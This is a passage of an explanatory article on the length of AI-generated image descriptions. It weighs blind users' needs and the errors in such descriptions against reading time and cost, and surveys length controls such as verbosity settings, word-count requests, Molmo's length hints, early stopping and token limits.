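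Most of the participants' stated goals were narrow. The most common were identifying something (21% of uses) and reading text, numbers or graphics (14%), while understanding a scene as a whole accounted for only 4%. Participants gave no goal in 22% of cases, and the one-sentence opening may have encouraged specific questions. Still, these figures suggest that people rarely want a full inventory.

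Some participants wanted more than a short opening. One, a potter, used the app to learn how his clay pieces looked to sighted people, and often wanted much more detail than the first sentence gave. Another said getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth" and preferred apps that needed less prompting. She also objected when the app called a setting "warm", because she did not want it to tell her how to feel. GPT-4o-mini's remark about "warm and soft" lighting in the photograph of the three girls could annoy her for the same reason.

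The same person may want different lengths at different times. *SceneScout* (2025) describes an AI tool that gives blind people access to street-view photographs. Its users preferred short and medium descriptions when previewing a route, and medium and long ones when exploring a neighbourhood. The details people want also vary. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) cites earlier research in which hair colour, for example, mattered on dating websites.

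Some of the better evidence that detail helps comes from studies of video. In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 blind and low-vision people compared machine-written descriptions of videos with existing human ones. Twenty-five said the detail in the machine-written descriptions helped them follow what was happening, and 28 praised their clarity. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven participants compared professional and machine-written narration in 28 trials. They chose the professional version 15 times and the machine-written one 13 times, which is effectively a tie with so few trials. They valued the professional version's concise wording and smooth flow, and they liked exhaustive lists of objects and on-screen text most in travel, nature and instructional videos.

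### Errors and omissions a listener can't check

A sighted reader can often catch a mistake in a description by looking at the picture, but a blind reader usually has to rely on other senses, prior knowledge or another person. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, one participant asked an app whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app answered no, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould.

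The app's one-sentence openings were free of hallucinations 92% of the time, but it gave false information in reply to 22% of the 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photograph. The share was 35% for questions about text. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or a wrong cooking time. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5.

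This gap shows that a short opening only postpones the risk of error if the person then needs harder details, such as small print. The follow-up questions were about such details, so the gap does not show that short openings cause errors. The study took place in late 2024, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

*CANVAS* (2026) cites research by MacLeod and colleagues in which blind users trusted confidently worded captions too much. A long description may contain dozens of claims in the same confident tone, though the later ones tend to be less reliable.

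Leaving things out can mislead people too. *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision scientists found dense descriptions of figures hard to follow. But when an AI model described only some panels of a figure, one of the scientists concluded that the figure had no others. A short description for a reader who can't see the picture should therefore make clear what it omits, for example by giving the number of panels before describing two of them. Another scientist wanted to hear what a figure meant before hearing what it looked like, which would also let a listener stop early.

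### What length costs

The main drawback of a long description is the time it takes from the reader. The table is based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a listening speed of 180 words a minute, a price of $10 per million output tokens, and three words for every four tokens. The last two rows use average lengths from the CapProbe test.

| Description | Words | Reading | Listening | Output cost for a million pictures |
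|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption of the three girls | 9 | 2 s | 3 s | $120 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paragraph about them | 76 | 19 s | 25 s | $1,010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 167 | 42 s | 56 s | $2,220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 421 | 105 s | 140 s | $5,610 |

Listening speeds vary widely, and setting a screen reader to 360 words a minute would halve the listening times. But the Chatbot Arena voters who favoured longer captions could skim them, which is much harder to do by ear. If the one detail a listener needs is equally likely to come anywhere in Gemini's description, the average wait is 70 seconds.

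The 339 extra tokens that gave Gemini about 16 more correct answers than GPT-5.5 cost a third of a cent at the assumed price, but they take 85 seconds to hear. If the listener's time is worth $15 an hour, those 85 seconds are worth 35 cents, about a hundred times the cost of the tokens. A provider that counts only its own spending therefore leaves out nearly all of the cost of a long answer.

### Where long descriptions pay

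The extra time is worthwhile for some purposes. Someone exploring an unfamiliar street, following a nature film or checking how a sculpture looks may want the small details for their own sake. A fuller description can also tell people who can't see the picture about things they wouldn't know to ask about, such as a cat in the kitchen.

Long descriptions also help with search, because the person who writes a description can't know what others will look for. The ranking test by Kapur and colleagues is essentially a search through 5,000 photographs, and GPT-4o-mini's detailed descriptions did best. When Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained PaliGemma to write longer captions, retrieval software found the right street scene more than twice as often. An archive that holds the kitchen photograph should index the lemons and the cat, since someone may want a picture of either.

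Detailed captions also help train image generators, which learn from pairs of texts and pictures. If a caption doesn't mention the blue wall behind the three girls, it can't help the generator connect the words "blue wall" with that part of the picture. Padding doesn't help the generator either, and a false detail teaches it a false connection.

In search and training, software processes the text, so a longer description costs more money but doesn't take up a reader's time. A website can store a 400-word description for its search index and still show visitors one sentence.

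## Setting the length by instruction, length hint and token limit

People who use a finished model can't retrain it, but they can influence the length of its answers. A website may need this control if it shows visitors one sentence and its model tends to write a paragraph. The loosest control is a setting that encourages shorter answers. The strictest is a token limit, which guarantees that no answer exceeds a set length but doesn't select what the answer contains.

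### Verbosity settings

Developers using OpenAI's GPT-5 models can set a parameter called verbosity to low, medium (the default) or high, so an app can offer short and long answers with the same prompt. OpenAI says in its guide to GPT-5.5 that low is often the better starting point for concise answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* reports how many tokens GPT-5-mini used for two requests at low, medium and high verbosity. A poem about a boy and his dog took 560, 849 and 1,288 tokens, and a program that sorts numbers took 575, 943 and 2,381. Going from low to high therefore multiplied the count by 2.3 for the poem and 4.1 for the program. The text the user reads may have grown by a larger factor, because the counts probably include hidden reasoning. The shortest poem has 189 words, or about 250 tokens, so the other 300 or so were probably reasoning.

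OpenAI concludes that the setting "reliably scales" length while preserving correctness. Two requests with one answer per setting are very little evidence for that, and neither request included a picture. On its help page about response length, OpenAI more cautiously says that verbosity influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit.

The same setting may also produce different lengths after an update. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* calls the model "especially token-efficient", so a developer who switches to it should measure answer lengths again.

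### Asking for a number of words

Most people control length by asking for what they want. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tested 26 models on tasks without pictures, reports that most followed requests for short texts reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. In an early test with pictures, *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), GPT-4o followed 14 of 15 requests that constrained sentence length, word choice or perspective, while Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, followed five.

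In a much larger test, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026, *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*) had nine models critique 1,227 photographs that people had posted on a Reddit forum for feedback. Critiquing a photograph, like describing one, requires choosing what to mention. Human critiques averaged 54 words. The table gives the average word counts for the seven models that received all four requests.

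| Model | No limit | 50–150 words | 30–60 words | 20–45 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 381 | 122 | 49 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 377 | 119 | 48 | 40 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 240 | 151 | 58 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 268 | 129 | 58 | 38 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 281 | 112 | 59 | 52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 314 | 143 | 78 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 353 | 150 | 118 | 97 |

When asked for 50 to 150 words, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 stayed within the range almost every time, while Llama 3.2 and the two LLaVA models did so less than half the time. Every response outside the range was too long. The first three models still averaged 101 to 122 words, about twice the human length, so someone who wants 50 words would do better to ask for a range that ends near 50.

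The figures for LLaVA-1.6 are misleading because its output seems to have mostly run until a token limit cut it off, whatever length was requested. Ghiasvand and colleagues set token limits of 200, 160 and 130 for the three ranges, and the model averaged about three quarters of a word per permitted token each time. With the widest range, 92% of its critiques ended without final punctuation, yet 50% counted as within the range. At least 42% were therefore counted as within the range but apparently unfinished.

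Extra instructions can make a model less likely to follow a length instruction. When the request also listed aspects to consider, such as lighting and colour, the share of critiques within 50 to 150 words fell from 74% to 63% across the seven models. For InternVL3-8B it fell from 87% to 34%.

### Narrow ranges are harder

Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, asked for much narrower ranges. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL described COCO photographs while following instructions on vocabulary and sentence structure. One task called for a single sentence of 10–14 or 20–24 words, and in the table, answers up to two words outside the range count as correct. The other task allowed several sentences but required 15–20 or 30–40 words, with no margin. "Trained" models learned from 1,752 descriptions that a larger model wrote to meet the first task's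 requirements.

| Model size | One sentence, untrained | One sentence, trained | Several sentences, untrained | Several sentences, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 87% | 97% | 67% | 81% |
| 8 billion | 77% | 98% | 57% | 66% |
| 32 billion | 53% | 98% | 7% | 21% |

In this test, the largest model followed length requests least closely, whereas the strongest models did best in the critique test. The width of the requested range probably explains part of the difference. After a further round of preference training, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 25 words when asked for 15–20, and 43 when asked for 30–40. With a range as wide as 50 to 150 words, a model could miss its target by that much and still comply.

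Such misses may matter little to readers. In a separate study with single sentences, people rated how well the text fit the requested length, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 out of 5 before training and 4.7 after.

Developers can also reward a model directly for following instructions. In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 13,547 training requests with an average of three constraints each, including limits on length. Software checked every constraint, and the reward was the share that the answer met. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a similar test from 79% to 89%, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 65% to 88%. In one task, asking for a joke about a busy supermarket in exactly four short sentences, InternVL wrote one sentence before training and four afterwards. The scores combine all kinds of constraint, so they don't show how much the models improved at following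 length instructions.

Developers can set a standing length limit in the system message, which holds their instructions to the model. A user may then make a conflicting request, such as asking for full detail. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) describes a benchmark for such conflicts in image tasks. It scores obedience and correctness separately, which is sensible for length limits because a model could obey one by leaving out the answer.

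### Shorter answers can still try to cover everything

A 50-word limit makes a writer choose what matters most, but models choose less strictly than people do. Ghiasvand and colleagues used keywords to check which of seven aspects each critique mentioned: composition, lighting, colour, exposure, technique, mood and subject. Adding up the percentages of critiques that mention each aspect gives the average number of aspects per critique.

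| Writer | Words | Aspects mentioned | Words per aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Gemma 4, 50–150 words | 122 | 4.9 | 25 |
| Gemma 4, 30–60 words | 49 | 3.6 | 14 |

With the tighter limit, Gemma 4 dropped about a quarter of the aspects and cut the space for each of the rest nearly in half. It still mentioned almost twice as many aspects as people did, while using only slightly more words than they did. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the keyword check missed more aspects in the human critiques, which use fewer technical terms. But the result resembles GPT-4o-mini's description of the living room, which still listed most of the objects under a 200-character limit.

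*IF-VidCap* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, also found a notable difference between how well models control a caption's format and how well they control its content. A word limit is mostly a format instruction, so to influence the content, the user has to say what the text is for or what to leave out.

Asking for three separate critiques in one answer helped somewhat. Even without a word limit, each critique was shorter, with the seven models' averages ranging from 65 to 114 words, and covered fewer aspects.

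### Format phrases and style tags

A request can also specify the form of an answer. Many training questions about pictures have answers of one or two words, such as "blue" or "yes", and a model trained on them may give equally short answers in conversation. To prevent this, LLaVA-1.5's developers added an instruction to these questions to answer with a single word or phrase. The model learned to associate that wording with short answers, so users can also include it when they want one.

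For Molmo, Deitke and colleagues instead put a tag such as "vqa2:" before each question from a short-answer collection, so the model learned to use that collection's style only when the tag was present. People are unlikely to type such a tag by accident, which protects ordinary conversations from one-word answers. A version of Molmo whose instruction training used only academic question collections shows why this matters. People preferred its answers to the standard model's in only 17% of comparisons, excluding ties. Its short answers may not be the only reason, because that stage of its training also left out the newer data that the standard model received.

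Long texts can also crowd out short answers during training, because the loss adds up over tokens. A 4,000-token video caption would normally count as much as 4,000 one-token answers. The developers of *Molmo2* therefore gave video captions a fixed weight of 0.1 and reduced the weight of most other answers according to their length:

weight per token = 4 / √n

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The whole answer then has a weight of 4√n, so a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a one-token answer instead of a hundred times.

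### Molmo's length hint

Deitke and colleagues also trained Molmo to accept a number that sets the length of a caption. They calculated this hint for each training caption in four steps:

1. Count the characters in the caption.
2. Add random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 25.
3. Divide by 15 and round down.
4. Put the result in the prompt 90% of the time, and leave it out the other 10% so that the model also learns to write without a hint.

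For a caption of 1,240 characters and noise of +12, the hint is 1,252 / 15 ≈ 83.5, rounded down to 83, and the prompt is "long_caption_83:". Someone who later wants about 600 characters, or roughly 100 words, would use a hint of 40.

The average caption came within 10 characters, or less than two words, of the expected length, though individual captions may have missed by more. Short hints lowered recall, because the model described fewer things, but they could raise precision. Deitke and colleagues explain that short captions tend to focus on the most noticeable parts of a picture, which are also easier to get right.

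Length hints made Molmo slightly better overall. Its caption score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 53.0 to 54.1, and its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 76.2 to 76.9. One plausible reason is that a picture doesn't show how long an annotator talked about it. Without a hint, the model has to predict where each training caption ends, and the loss penalizes its errors.

The noise was meant to make the hint a guideline, so that a very plain picture would get a short caption even with a high hint, but it seems too small for that. A standard deviation of 25 characters is about four words, so in training a high hint nearly always came with a long caption. The model had little chance to learn when to ignore the hint, and a high hint for a photograph of a bare wall could still produce padding.

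A length hint works only if the developer has trained the model to use it. In Molmo's later instruction training, ordinary requests replaced the "long_caption" codes, so people chatting with the finished model can't rely on those codes. Developers still use length hints in caption training, including for Molmo2. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) describes a captioning model with separate controls for length, descriptiveness and how unusual the words are. When Nishida and Ishiguro trained their own version on captions for 500 photographs, 74% of its sentences came within two words of the requested range.

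### Stopping at the end of a sentence

Software outside the model can also end the text. Nishida and Ishiguro tested a simple rule that stops the model at the end of the first sentence that brings the text to both the minimum number of words and the requested number of sentences.

The rule works well because overlong descriptions could often have ended at an earlier full stop. Nishida and Ishiguro examined 253 descriptions in which the trained 32-billion-parameter model had exceeded the 40-word limit. In 232 of them, the model had already reached a full stop with an acceptable number of words and sentences but continued.

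Without training, only 5% of the 32-billion-parameter model's descriptions met the requirements for vocabulary, syntax and length. Adding the rule, an external check at each full stop, raised this to 35%, while training without the rule raised it only to about 11%.

In a judge model's check of 30 photographs, the early-stopping rule raised the precision of the further-trained 32-billion-parameter model's claims by 1.4 points but lowered its recall of important facts by 4.8 points. The rule relies on the model putting the main things first, and it can't shorten a single long sentence.

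### Token limits

A token limit is the only one of these controls that no answer can exceed. Developers set it with "max_output_tokens" on OpenAI's current interface. The interface has no setting for a minimum length, so anyone who wants a longer answer has to ask for it.

The token limit is not part of the model's input, so the model writes what it would have written anyway until the software cuts it off. In the critique test, the 200-token limit left 21% of Llama 3.2's critiques and 38% of LLaVA-OneVision's without final punctuation, a sign that they had stopped mid-sentence.

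Even a well-placed cut doesn't change the order of the text. GPT-4o-mini's paragraph about the three girls could end neatly after 48 words, but readers wouldn't learn that the girls are playing a video game. A writer who planned for 48 words could have mentioned the game first.

When a model reasons before answering, the token limit covers the reasoning too, so the model can use up a low limit before the answer begins.

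One example on OpenAI's help page combines a request for a summary of about 80 words with a limit of 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. A 95-word summary would therefore lose the end of its last sentence. A limit of 200 tokens would still prevent a very long answer and would rarely cut off a good one, at least from a model that doesn't reason first.

Developers can also choose a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the answer when the model writes it. OpenAI suggests "6." to end a numbered list after five items. The same sequence would cut off a description containing "a wall about 6.5 metres long" at the number.

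### Choosing a control for three uses

Someone sends the photograph of the kitchen and asks whether the stove is on. If the prompt asks for a single word, the model would answer "yes" and leave out the tea towel near the flame. "Answer in one sentence and mention any danger" lets the model include the towel. An app could also set verbosity to low, with a generous token limit as a safeguard. A newer model won't necessarily be brief by default. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a text-only test, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 had the best overall score for avoiding unnecessary text, ahead of many newer models.

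Alt text on a web page is the description that a screen reader reads aloud in place of a picture. For the catalogue of holiday flats, the request could be "In 10 to 20 words, describe this kitchen for someone choosing a holiday flat." A good answer would be "Bright kitchen with white cupboards, a gas stove and a sink under the window." Stating the purpose matters as much as the word limit, because it makes the model more likely to leave out irrelevant details, such as the cat in the picture.

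Software can count the words and ask for another version if the text is too long. When Nishida and Ishiguro generated four sentences with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and picked one using their rules, the share that met all the requirements rose from 25% to 45%. In their multi-sentence task, the same model kept to the word range less often when it shortened its own longer description (54%) than when it worked directly from the picture (67%). A token limit is a poor choice for alt text because a listener may not be able to tell what the cut-off words were.

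**Captions for a training set.** An image generator has to handle both short and long requests, so its training captions should vary in length. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) generated short, medium and long captions for each picture. When a picture also had an original caption, training used a generated one 80% of the time, picked with equal probability from the three lengths, so each length was used about 27% of the time.

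Longer captions may help train image generators, but the evidence doesn't separate length from caption quality. *i1* (2026) trained an image generator on each of five sets of captions written by different Qwen models, and the sets with longer captions tended to give better results. The stronger captioning models probably also made fewer mistakes.

For such a collection, a length hint is the most convenient control if the captioning model supports one. Otherwise, three differently worded requests can produce the three lengths. The token limit should be high, and the developer should discard any caption that reaches it. If the captions will train a VLM, an unfinished caption could teach it to stop mid-sentence.
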